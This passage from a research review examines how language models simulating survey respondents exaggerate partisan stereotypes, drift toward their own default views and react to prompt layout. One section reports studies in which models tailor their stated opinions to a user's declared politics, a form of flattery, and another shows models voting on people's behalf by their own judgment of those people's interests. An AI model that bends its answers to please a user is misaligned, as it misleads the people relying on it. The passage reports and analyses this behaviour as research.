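The most accurate model Shor and colleagues tested, Claude 3 Haiku, was right 72% of the time and made 35% fewer errors than always guessing the majority answer would. But many of the questions concern abortion, guns, immigration and health care, on which the parties differ sharply. The draft doesn't compare the models with a table of each party's most common answers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required knowing more than a person's party. The abstract attributes the models' answers largely to partisan stereotypes,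 with much less evidence that they make good use of other facts about a person.

An organization might use a simulated public to find out which political group has the most confidence in banks, so that it can direct a campaign at that group. Chen and colleagues tested decisions of this kind across all their questions and groupings. When Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the median gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the real gap on the American survey. The model picked the wrong group as the highest in half of all cases, and in 72% of cases on the World Values Survey.

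Some of these wrong picks must be due to chance, because a sample of about 100 people leaves few in each group and the top two groups can easily swap places. A wrong pick also matters little when two groups have almost the same views. Divisions that the model invents are more worrying. On one question about whether the government should provide for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while simulated ones differed by 74. An organization acting on that result would write separate messages for groups that hold nearly the same opinion.

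### How little simulated people differ from one another

*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) starts from individual choices, whereas most of the studies above start from a label and measure how much it explains. In the study, 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults each chose between two policy proposals 20 times. Models from three open families (Qwen, Gemma and Ministral) then made the same choices, given only each person's age, sex and position on a numbered left-right scale.

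To measure variety, the study used a neural network that places people and proposals on a two-dimensional map based on people's choices. The study mapped the real and simulated people separately, then rotated, shifted and rescaled the simulated map to bring its proposals as close as possible to those on the real map. After this adjustment, the variance of the simulated people's positions was 0.4–6.2% of the variance for real people in Chile, 8.6–10.5% in France and 2.5–4.3% in Brazil. Because variance is measured in squared distance, the typical simulated person was between 6% and 32% as far from the center as the typical real person.

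These figures may overstate the loss of variety, partly because the profiles were so sparse that they limit variety by themselves, as Fuentes-Jofre and Candia acknowledge. At a temperature of zero, the model will always answer a question the same way for two women of the same age and political position, whatever it has learned about Chileans.

The other reason is the rescaling. A least-squares fit shrinks a map whose points match the target poorly, and in Chile the distances between proposals on the two maps had a correlation of only 0.02 to 0.14. Suppose the simulated and real maps were equally spread out, but the proposals' positions on them correlated at only 0.3. The fit would multiply every distance on the simulated map by 0.3 and every variance by 0.09, so the simulated map would appear to have 91% less variance than the real one when the two had started out equal. The finding that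 simulated people vary less held in every repetition of the mapping, but Bang and colleagues' figures for the spread within parties (41–91% of the human level) are a safer guide to how much less.

The Chilean results also show that a model can misread a label altogether. The first prompt gave each person's political position as a number from 1 to 10 without indicating which end was the left. Qwen's simulated left and right tended to favor the opposite proposals from their real counterparts, with a correlation of −0.44 between the real and simulated divides. Labeling the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right" raised the correlation to +0.41.

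After that correction, the model distinguished left from right but exaggerated the difference. In Chile, the simulated divide between left and right was about 2.7 times as large as the real one, and the variance of people's positions on the map fell from 6.2% of the human figure to 1.6%. In France and Brazil, the divide was 1.1 to 1.6 times as large as the real one.

Giving the models a person's political position also did not help them match that individual's choices. On a common set of choices in Chile, the models agreed with the real person 53–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A rule that always picked the more popular proposal agreed 68% of the time, and a simple predictor that added people's demographic characteristics agreed 69%. With the unlabeled scale, adding a person's political position lowered the models' agreement with that person in all six comparisons.

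### The same profile in a different order

Changes that should make no difference can alter the results considerably. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, the same facts about 200 people in 100 random orders. Support for a policy differed by 6 to 20 points between the lowest and highest runs, depending on the question. Support for restricting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. Two orders picked at random would usually differ by only a few points, though, because the standard deviation was between 1 and 4 points.

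Models newer than GPT-3.5 have a similar weakness. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options on the American survey, about 10% of the two Claude models' answers changed. Presenting the profile as a sentence instead of a list changed about 9%, while repeating the identical question changed only 1–3%. In Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's study, swapping the positions of the two proposals changed 12–31% of choices, even at a temperature of zero.

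This instability limits what we can conclude from the other figures. If a model's answer changes when "agree" is listed last, it doesn't reflect a stable opinion for the simulated person, stereotyped or otherwise. Small differences between models in a single study, such as an index of +0.05 against +0.08, may come from the prompt's layout as much as from the models. But the exaggeration itself is too large and too consistent across surveys for layout to explain it.

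### Republicans, Democrats and independents

Shor and colleagues' draft has the most evidence on which party the models portray least accurately. It compares the real and simulated percentages supporting a policy on each of the 30 questions and reports each model's median error. That error was largest for Republicans in 30 of the 31 models listed, and for independents in the other, GPT-5 mini. The middle-ranked model was off by 12 points for Democrats, 16 for independents and 28 for Republicans.

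Measured by ideal points, however, simulated Democrats were further from real Democrats than simulated Republicans were from real Republicans in 18 of 27 models. Both results can be correct, because a large shift in ideal point barely changes a percentage that is already near 0 or 100. Suppose that 90% of real Democrats and 99% of simulated ones support a proposal, while 60% of real Republicans and 25% of simulated ones do. The error is 9 points for Democrats and 35 for Republicans. On the scale used earlier, with b equal to 1, the simulated Democrats are 2.4 units from the real ones, and the simulated Republicans are only 1.5 units from theirs.

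For a pollster who reports percentages, the errors are therefore largest for Republicans. Real Democrats may be closer to agreement on these questions, which leaves less room for error, so the difference doesn't show that models have learned more about Democrats. A left lean in the models' own answers does not seem to explain it either, because that should pull simulated Republicans toward the center. In the draft's figures, simulated Republicans are to the right of real ones in 26 of 27 models, and simulated Democrats are to the left of real ones in 25.

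Of the 27 models, 16 portrayed independents more accurately than any other group. This is expected if the errors come from exaggerating the party line, because independents do not have one. The typical model's percentages for independents were still off by 16 points, so models can portray a group inaccurately even when there is no stereotype to exaggerate.

Models also overuse labels other than party. Qi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model vote on behalf of real Americans in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, but their vote shares for some demographic groups were off by 10 points or more. Leaving gender out of the profiles reduced the largest error for a gender group by 42% with Claude and 22% with Llama, without lowering accuracy. Claude had presumably been treating men and women as more different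 than they were. Leaving out race, however, increased the average error for racial groups by more than 40%. Removing labels is therefore not a general solution, because models can exaggerate a label that is also informative.

### Are rare groups worse off?

Companies that sell simulated respondents often recommend them for groups that are hard to survey. Shor and colleagues conclude that the models get substantially worse for less common groups, such as Black Republicans, but their table for GPT-3.5 only partly supports this.

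| Group | People in the survey | Mean error | Issues with the correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 7,701 | 17.6 points | 90% |
| Independents | 5,168 | 16.7 points | 70% |
| Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 points | 80% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 points | 83% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 points | 90% |
| Black independents | 514 | 18.9 points | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 points | 50% |

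The mean error for Black Republicans is slightly smaller than for Republicans overall. But the simulated majority matched the real one on only 15 of the 30 issues, which is no better than chance. If Black Republicans are more evenly divided than White Republicans, an error of the same size will more often turn a majority into a minority. The small sample also matters, since percentages from 121 people have a margin of error of up to 9 points.

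Mean error is 3 points higher for Black Democrats than for Democrats overall, and 2 points higher for Black independents than for independents overall. These gaps are small compared with the gap between Democrats and Republicans. In this table, the size of the error depends far more on a person's party than on how rare their group is. The table covers a single old model, so the pattern might not hold for newer ones.

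### People whose views cut across their label

Exaggerated labels leave less room for people with mixed views. Suppose two unrelated issues each divide the public in half. If answers to them have a correlation of r, the share of people who take the liberal side on one and the conservative side on the other is

(1 − r) / 2

With a correlation of 0.15, 42.5% of people hold mixed views. If the correlation is 4.65 times as large, as in GPT-6.1-Sol's answers, the share falls to 15%. Almost two-thirds of the people with mixed views are then missing, and the conflicted conservatives described earlier are among those most likely to be left out.

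Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested whether the problem persists when a profile states the unusual view outright, using models that are now several generations old. They gave each model a label and an opinion, such as a political liberal who supports more military spending, and asked for statements that this person would make. They called a persona *incongruous* if the label makes the opinion less likely among real people. Another model, GPT-4, classified each statement as supporting the stated opinion or its opposite, and its classifications closely matched those of human raters.

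Averaged across politics, race and gender, the models expressed the stated opinion 9.7% less reliably for incongruous personas than for congruous ones. The difference was largest in politics, where 92.5% of statements matched the stated opinion for congruous personas and 75.9% did for incongruous ones. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 100% and 83.5%. The prompt gave the opinion, so the models did not have to infer it. Even so, about a quarter of the statements for incongruous political personas supported the opposite opinion, which is usually the one people expect from the label.

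Such personas are common among real people. Liu and colleagues identified the ten beliefs most strongly associated with each side, and found that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the other side's ten. Someone who holds only one is still fairly typical of their own side, but a model can misrepresent them on that issue.

More recent research has not settled whether current models still exaggerate. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models with backstories of real people from Pew surveys. With prompting alone, all three models answered exactly 13.8% of political questions correctly, which suggests that each was giving everyone the same answer. That would be a cruder failure than stereotyping. The paper also compared congruous with incongruous personas,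 but only on the wording of free-text answers, such as how often words were repeated, and found hardly any difference under simple prompting. Neither result measures how often a model overrides an unusual opinion.

Some evidence also suggests that models make fewer unsupported guesses about a person when they have information that contradicts a stereotype. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) examined what 12 models infer about users, with 150 invented personas that were not specifically political. The information the models had did not support 44.8% of their inferences about personas who fit a stereotype, compared with 37.0% for personas who defied one. The share was lower for the second group in all 12 models. Stereotyped inferences in particular fell from 12.7% to 7.6%. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, since a model may guess less about an unusual person and still get that person's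 unusual opinion wrong.

Mixed labels may also affect the two parties differently. *General Decision Models* (2026) simulated the 2024 presidential election with models that give a probability for each choice instead of writing an answer. Simulated liberal Republicans crossed over to Kamala Harris about twice as often as simulated conservative Democrats crossed over to Donald Trump. Real voters may also have crossed over at different rates, so the imbalance alone doesn't prove an error. But when the profiles contained only demographic facts, every state the models got wrong was one they gave to Harris and Trump had won, so they probably did make some Republicans too likely to vote for Harris.

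## When does the model's own leaning fill the gap?

Most of the errors described so far come from party stereotypes. But a model can also fill a gap with its *default answer*, the answer it gives when the prompt describes no person. On American politics, default answers tend to be liberal. The stereotype moves a simulated Republican too far to the right, while the default moves the same Republican back to the left. For simulated liberals, both usually move answers to the left. The default may also explain why the simulated 2024 election described earlier erred only in Harris's favor when the profiles left out politics.

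A model's overall lean is a poor guide to its default answer on any one issue. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compares 43 models with American voters, legislators and judges, and shows that models can look moderate overall because strongly partisan positions on different topics cancel out. The default answer also depends on how the question is worded. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their default answers to policy proposals. Claude Sonnet opposed raising the minimum wage, but also opposed keeping it where it was or lowering it.

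### A three-way test

Researchers can test whether a model is using the stereotype or the default by asking about an issue on which the party's typical view, the default answer and the person's recorded view all differ, and checking which one the model returns. The question needs at least three answer options, because on a yes/no question at least two of these views must be the same.

A survey question on whether the country should increase immigration, decrease it or keep it the same could show whether a model is using a party stereotype or its own default. All four of Fulay and colleagues' models supported an increase by default. If most Republicans in the survey want a decrease, researchers could select the Republicans who answered "keep it the same" and give the model each person's profile without that answer. If the model returns "decrease", it is using the party stereotype, and if it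 returns "increase", it is using its default.

"Keep it the same" is harder to interpret. The profile may contain a clue to the person's real view, but a compromise between the stereotype and the default would also produce this middle answer. Running the same test on Republicans who do want a decrease can check for this. If the model returns "keep it the same" for 20% of both groups, it is not detecting anything about the individuals.

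"Decrease" is not necessarily a mistake either, since it is the best single guess for someone known only as a Republican. The test shows where an answer came from, but not whether the model gives it too often.

Democrats are harder to test because their party's typical view usually matches the model's default view. The test then requires an issue where the two differ, such as the minimum wage, which Claude Sonnet opposes raising.

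### Predicting a vote and judging an interest

Fulay and colleagues' main experiment shows how much the influence of a model's default leaning depends on the instruction. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 invented American voters (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all since superseded) then voted on 15 policies on each person's behalf. Ten policies were contested, such as universal health coverage and stricter abortion laws. The other five concerned carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride and vaccines, topics on which experts largely agree. The models also voted on a reversed wording of each policy.

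The models voted under two kinds of instruction, named after two theories of political representation. As a *delegate*, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a *trustee*, it judged what would be good for the person, by scoring the benefit of a "yes" and of a "no" from 0 to 100. One version of the trustee instruction asked for a short-term and a long-term score, which the researchers combined as

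U = α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit

The option with the higher U gets the vote, and a low α gives more weight to the long term. For example, Claude scored both votes on universal health coverage for Maria, an invented Republican who cares for her elderly parents. It gave "yes" 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and "no" 75 and 50. With α at 0.2, "yes" wins 67 to 55. With α at 0.8, "no" wins 70 to 58, and the two tie at 0.5. As a delegate, Claude had predicted that Maria would vote no.

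The other version asked for a score for each of six five-year periods and added them up:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here α works the other way round. At 1, all thirty years count equally, and at 0, only the first five count.

On the contested policies, trustee votes weighted toward the long term matched the model's default more often than delegate votes did. Agreement rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet, from 65% to 78% for Claude Haiku, from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 62% to 73% for GPT-4o mini. Support for more immigration, averaged over the four models, rose from 59% to 92%. Almost all of the change came from some kinds of voters:

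| Invented voters | Agreement with the default as delegate | Agreement with the default as trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Weighted by their numbers, the Republicans add about 15 points to the overall figure, slightly more than the whole net rise. One reason is that their votes had the most room to change, since the delegate votes for Democrats already matched the mostly liberal defaults. The other is that several of the policies offer a direct benefit, such as a pension, health coverage or housing. A delegate can go by the party label, but a trustee has to consider the person's finances, and these policies help people with low incomes most.

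The pension vote for Margaret, another invented Republican, shows this. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted a "no" because of her conservative values. As a trustee, it noted her poor health and the family she supports, and scored "yes" at 85 and 90 and "no" at 50 and 40. "Yes" wins at every value of α, so the vote changed because the question changed, not because of the weight on the long term.

Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustee voting brings in the model's own bias. Their tables only partly support this, because trustee votes sometimes moved away from the model's default. By default, Claude Haiku opposed considering race and gender in hiring and admissions, but its votes in favor rose from 43% as a delegate to 74% as a trustee. Claude Sonnet's votes for a higher minimum wage rose from 64% to 72%, also against its default. The trustee instruction seems to raise support for any policy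 that promises somebody a benefit, whatever the model's default.

As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted for higher tariffs on behalf of 97% of the voters and for low tariffs on behalf of all of them, so it was mostly just agreeing with whichever proposal it was given. The other three models passed this check on immigration. When the proposal was to limit immigration, they voted against the proposal more often as trustees than as delegates.

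The researchers obtained the defaults by asking each model whether a policy would benefit society as a whole. That question is closer to the trustee's than to the delegate's, which may also inflate the agreement. On the expert-consensus policies, the default and the expert view nearly always match. So when support for restricting carbon emissions rises from 75% to almost 100%, we can't tell from the votes whether the model is drawing on scientific knowledge or on its own leaning.

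The biggest limit is that the voters are invented, so nobody can check whether 19% is too low for Republicans like these or 62% too high. The delegate votes may well be caricatures, in which case the trustee votes could be closer to what real Republicans want, even though the model reached them in a different way. GPT-4o also wrote the biographies, so some of the stereotyping may have been in them before any voting began.

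### Answering a user who states their politics

Chatbot users often reveal their politics while asking for something else, and two studies from 2026 measured how this changes a model's answers. Here the model is asked for its own opinion rather than a prediction of the user's. A model could change its answers for conservatives without knowing what they think, and even one that predicted their opinions perfectly might give every user the same answer.

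Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and compared each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 questions that divide the parties most, the models were closer to Democrats 70–77% of the time. That share fell to 14–43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and rose only to 85–93% when it began "As a progressive Democrat".

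On the study's main measure, the distance between a model's answers and a party's on the answer scale, the conservative introduction moved the models about eight times as far as the progressive one. The imbalance is smaller when counted by question. The conservative introduction moved the models by 28 to 62 points, and the progressive one moved them by 10 to 17.

An obvious explanation is that answers already close to the Democrats' have little room to move further left. The models that leaned furthest left also moved furthest right for the conservative user (a correlation of 0.80). Törnberg and Schimmel take this as evidence that the models adapt to their audience rather than hold a fixed ideology. This evidence is weak because there are only six models and the pattern is partly arithmetic. If all the models end up in a similar place for a conservative user, those that start further left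 must move further.

Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, show why the distance a model moves can mislead about how well it follows a prompt. Suppose a model starts at 70 on a scale from 0 (right) to 100 (left), and that a left-wing prompt moves it to 95 and a right-wing prompt to 10. Measured by distance, it follows the right-wing prompt better, because it moved 60 points rather than 25. But it ended 10 points from the right-wing extreme and 5 from the left-wing one, so measured by final position it follows the left-wing prompt better.

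Törnberg and Schimmel also question whether the models' default answers assume no particular user. They asked the models which option the person asking wanted to hear. With no introduction, the models picked the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive user and 19% for a conservative one. In a separate check, 94% of the models' descriptions of the unknown user were of a researcher, pollster or academic. The default may therefore be partly an answer to an imagined academic, although a model might also name the option it would choose anyway and attribute it to the user. The default was fairly stable. Presenting the user as a student, a retiree or an ordinary American changed the answers less than a tenth as much as presenting the user as a conservative Republican did.

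Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues' *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used prompts that gave a short biography of the user, such as a liberal Black man in his 40s who finished secondary school, followed by a question from a national election survey. The 2,700 biographies varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. In the eight models in this analysis, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. Ideology explained 10–37% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, and no other trait explained more than 2%.

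Users can also signal their politics without stating them. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed only the loaded terms in a question, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". Seven open models switched sides in 16.9% of pairs, and three commercial ones did so in 4.2%. Some models also declined to answer, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable answer to only 59% of the prompts with biographies. It failed to answer conservative users more often than liberal ones.

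This study separates adapting to a user from simulating one less clearly than Törnberg and Schimmel's does. Its prompt is a first-person description followed by a survey question, the same format Argyle and colleagues used to simulate respondents. A model that reads "I am conservative" and then "Do you favor or oppose military assistance to Israel?" may be advising a conservative or answering as one. The wording "I want your view" avoids this ambiguity.

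### Profiles that leave out politics

The model's default leaning should matter most when a profile contains no political information. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this by giving GPT-6-sol eight policy choices from Korean surveys, with and without profiles of Korean citizens. The table shows five of the choices. The profiles in the middle column gave only sex, age, education and region.

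| Share choosing | No person described | Demographic profiles | Real Koreans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible work over higher parental-leave pay | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Environmental protection over growth | 100% | 95% | 68% |
| Tax benefits over cash for families | 0% | 15% | 56% |
| Renewable energy over recycling technology | 100% | 76% | 51% |
| Preparing for floods and heat over expanding renewables | 1% | 89% | 70% |

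On the first three choices, the profiles hardly moved the model from its default, and the real public was much more divided. On the last choice, though, four demographic facts turned near-unanimous support for renewables into near-unanimous support for flood and heat defenses, so near-unanimity alone doesn't show that an answer is the default. Across all eight questions, the average error fell from 41 points without profiles to 30 with them, and adding a full life story didn't reduce it further. But the profiles didn't help the model distinguish between demographic groups. When two groups in the survey differed in how much they favored a position, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

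Researchers can also look for the default by giving several models the same profiles. Jang and colleagues simulated 498 real participants in a 2017 poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The profiles listed party as well as age, sex, province and occupation. The share in favor of finishing ranged from 29% to 89% across six models, compared with 57% among the real participants. Because every model received the same profiles, the differences between their results must come from the models.

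Bućan and colleagues found the opposite with profiles that were almost entirely political. They instructed seven models to adopt 12 ideological personas, each described in a paragraph, and to answer 70 political questions. The persona explained 88% of the variation in economic views and 93% in social views, while the choice of model explained less than 3% of either. This result was likely because the researchers had designed the personas to be as different as possible, but it does show that a strong enough description overrides the differences between models' defaults.

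Real politicians come closest to meeting the needs of the three-way test because their parties' positions and their own votes are on record. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) simulated the choices of 710 members in 47 votes. When given no description of a member, two of the four models voted for all but four proposals, a pattern that matched the center-left and liberal groups best. All four models also predicted the center-left and progressive groups most accurately and the groups at the edges of the political spectrum least accurately.

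This pattern would be expected if the default were filling the gaps, but a simple tendency to vote yes could also produce it. Kreutner and colleagues described each proposal through speeches from the real debate, about two-thirds of which were favorable. When they replaced these with speeches that took the opposite side, the larger Llama model's votes in favor, with no member described, fell from 43 to 32, and simulated members of the far-left and far-right groups voted against proposals significantly more often. So the text about the proposal was also filling part of the gap. A stricter test would use members who abstained when their group voted against a proposal that the model supports by default. Because the models almost never predict abstentions, their errors would show whether they were following the group or the default.

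### Drift during a conversation

The default can also return gradually after a model has started out in character. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) simulated debates between Republicans and Democrats on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third speaker, whose only instruction was "You are an American", represented the default. After each round, every speaker rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. The default speaker's ratings stayed steady, while the partisans' ratings drifted toward them. The partisans still drifted toward the default when the researchers removed the default speaker, and even when two Republicans debated each other, whereas people in like-minded groups tend to become more extreme.

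Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed a small model's default views by training it on 2,000 answers it had written as a Republican, and reran the debates with the same characters. The default speaker moved toward Republican views, and so did the partisans. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because only the underlying model changed.

Jang and colleagues' experiments with newer models suggest that debate has little to do with the drift. Between 35% and 50% of their simulated citizens changed sides over three rounds. When each citizen spoke alone, without seeing what the others wrote, the groups ended in nearly the same place in five of six models. Repeating a person's starting position in one line of the prompt greatly reduced the switching. Groups tended to end on the side that most of the simulated citizens had chosen in the earlier survey, which on both climate questions was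 the opposite of the model's default answer when no person was described.

### Which one dominates, and where the evidence can't tell

When a profile states a person's politics and the instruction is to answer as that person, the stereotype usually affects recent models' answers more than the model's own leaning does. Bang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found that political labels influenced the answers too much. A strong pull toward a common default would have reduced that influence. A liberal default doesn't seem to explain the larger errors for Republicans, because most models placed them too far to the right.

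An older result looks more like a mixture. In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rate political statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

| GPT-4o's instruction | Conservative statements | Liberal statements |
|---|---|---|
| No identity | −1.53 | +2.43 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | +2.84 |
| Republican | +0.90 | −0.54 |

The simulated Democrat's answers are close to both ends of the scale, while the simulated Republican's are near the middle. The model's default leaning may have made the Republican's answers more moderate. But one of the conservative statements was that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker, and many real Republicans may not agree with that. Without answers from real people, the table can't show whether the simulated Republican is too moderate.

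The model's default leaning has more influence when the profile leaves out the person's politics, or when the model has to judge what is good for someone. It may also regain influence as a conversation gets longer. But a profile without politics doesn't guarantee a default answer, because demographic facts can push answers far from the default without making them accurate, as they did on flood defenses.

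For simulated Democrats, the evidence mostly can't separate the party stereotype from the model's own leaning. Both predict support for universal health coverage, for example, so a study that finds too much support can't show which is responsible.

For Republicans, errors from the stereotype and from the model's own leaning can cancel out. Suppose 40% of real Republicans support a policy, the stereotype alone would produce 10%, and the model's default answer is always "yes". If the model used its default for a third of these people and the stereotype for the rest, it would report 40% support. A pollster would see no error, and correcting only the stereotype would make the estimate worse.

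## Why do models fill gaps this way?

Researchers have proposed at least five reasons why models exaggerate what a political label reveals. The explanations are compatible, but they predict different errors.

### Judging a group by what sets it apart

People often judge a group by the traits that distinguish it from other groups, even when few of its members have them. Psychologists call this the *representativeness heuristic*. The economists Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, measure how representative a trait is with a ratio:

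representativeness = P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group)

About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. Red hair comes to mind because it is more than five times as common in this group, even though about nine in ten people of Irish descent don't have it.

The same habit would distort guesses about political views. Suppose real Republicans and Democrats answer a question about health insurance as shown in the table below. Then suppose someone picturing each party multiplies every true percentage by its ratio and rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

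| Preferred system | Republicans | Democrats | Ratio for Republicans | Republicans as pictured | Democrats as pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | 40% | 10% | 4 | 77% | 1% |
| Something in between | 40% | 40% | 1 | 19% | 24% |
| Government plan | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 4% | 75% |

The gap on private insurance grows from 30 points to about 75, and most of the variety within each party disappears. Republicans choose the middle answer as often as private insurance, but the middle answer largely drops out because Democrats choose it as often as Republicans do.

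For averages on a scale, Bordalo and colleagues' account gives a simpler formula:

estimated Republican average = (1 + γ) × real Republican average − γ × real Democratic average

An accurate estimate has a γ of 0. If Republicans really average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3, a γ of 0.5 gives estimates of 6 and 2, which doubles the gap. In general, the estimated gap is 1 + 2γ times the real one.

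Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to six models, all since superseded, in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*. They used ten policy questions from the American National Election Studies, which asks people for their own position and where they would place each party. The models placed each party, and the researchers compared these placements with the positions Democrats and Republicans gave for themselves.

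| Source of the estimate | γ | κ with no correction | κ after a warning | κ when asked for reasons | κ after revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 0.44 | – | – | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 11 | 17 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.76 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 83 | 22 | 22 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 115 | 27 | 33 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 69 | 22 | 19 | 41 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 45 | 27 | 23 | 14 |

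People exaggerated too, but every model exaggerated more on average. If γ is the same for both parties, the gap between the parties is 1.9 times the real one in people's guesses and 2.2 to 4.3 times in the models' guesses. The results varied widely, with standard deviations from 0.7 to 2.2, so the lower figures in the table are hard to tell apart from the human one. The models exaggerated less on a questionnaire about moral values, with γ between 0.02 and 0.90 for five of them and −0.33 for Llama 3 8B.

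The comparison is also imperfect because the survey asks where "the Democratic Party" stands. Many people would take that to mean its politicians, who are further from the other side than its voters are. Part of each γ may therefore reflect an accurate view of politicians rather than an exaggerated view of voters. This affects both people and models, so the difference between their γ values is better evidence than either value alone.

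Jeoung and colleagues also tested three corrections taken from research on human judgment. They warned the model about the heuristic, asked it to give reasons, or explained the heuristic after it had answered and asked for a revised answer. They measured the effect with κ. To calculate it, they took the answer that most distinguishes a party in the model's estimates and divided that answer's ratio by the share of real party members who give it. In the health insurance example, κ is 4 / 0.4 = 10 for the real percentages and about 129 for the pictured ones.

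Asking for reasons lowered κ in all six models, and by a large amount in four. Llama 3 8B and Qwen were already below 18, the κ of party members' own answers, even though their γ shows that they exaggerated. A lower κ means that a model relies less on unusual but distinctive answers, but the model can still place the parties the wrong distance apart.

The formula also predicts that a tiny real difference will stay fairly small, which doesn't fit the invented split between education levels described earlier. That gap grew from under 5 points to 74, which would require a γ of about 7, four times the highest average in the table. Representativeness may describe how models exaggerate real differences, but it can't easily explain the differences they invent.

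### What people write about partisans

A model might exaggerate because the people who wrote its training text do. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) asked people to answer moral questions as a typical liberal or a typical conservative would. Participants overstated the real differences between the two groups. In *The Parties in Our Heads*, Ahler and Sood (2018) found that Americans thought 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when about 2% did. They also thought 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when about 6% were.

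Differences in who writes about politics could distort the text further. People who write about it at length presumably follow it closely, and in Converse's account, such people have opinions that fit together. Someone who is conservative on taxes and liberal on abortion, and rarely thinks about either, writes little about them. This could explain why models exaggerate more than the average survey respondent. A model that only copied ordinary people's beliefs about the parties should have a γ near 0.44.

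Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, compared models directly with partisan writing. They told eight open models to respond as an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican, then measured how the models' internal representations of concepts changed. For example, they measured how closely the contrast between hard and soft lined up with the contrast between good and bad. They took the same measurements from simple models of word meaning, which they trained on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails.

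Across 528 pairs of contrasts, the differences between the liberal and conservative personas had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences between the two kinds of partisan text. A one-line persona therefore produces associations much like those in partisan media. But all of the comparison text came from politically engaged sources and none from ordinary party supporters, so the study can't show whether the personas resemble activists more than voters.

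Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, looked for the associations in training text. They studied misinformation rather than policy, but found a similar distortion. They used three surveys, two American and one South Korean, in which a total of 1,571 people rated false claims about health, climate change or pandemic politics. The models rated the same claims using profiles of each person's demographics, attitudes, habits and circle of discussion partners.

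| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in answers explained by the profile | 4–23% | 58–87% |
| Correlation between believing a claim and being willing to share it | 0.34–0.61 | 0.74–0.96 |

The models also gave the wrong weight to parts of the profile. Both attitudes and discussion partners helped to predict real people's answers, but for simulated people, removing the facts about discussion partners made almost no difference. The models gave far too much weight to political leaning, trust in science and social media use.

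Choi and colleagues then examined 42,583 passages of reasoning that models had written before answering. Political leaning and trust in science came up most often, and personal networks much less often. They also searched an open training corpus and found 187 passages that linked misinformation to the kinds of facts given in the profiles. Trust in science, social media use and health literacy appeared often, and each was usually linked to misinformation in a consistent direction, such as low trust with more false beliefs. A model trained on such text could learn that these links exist without learning how weak they are.

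Choi and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory, and it doesn't establish a cause. The corpus is the training data of one open model family, and companies keep the training data of most leading models secret. The explained variance may also be high partly because the researchers averaged many models' answers before analyzing them. If half of the variation in each model's answers is random and independent of the other models, averaging ten models raises the share that a profile can explain from 50% to 91%. But averaging wouldn't explain why the models ignored personal networks, and that result fits the idea that they rely on what people write about most.

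### Training toward a preferred answer

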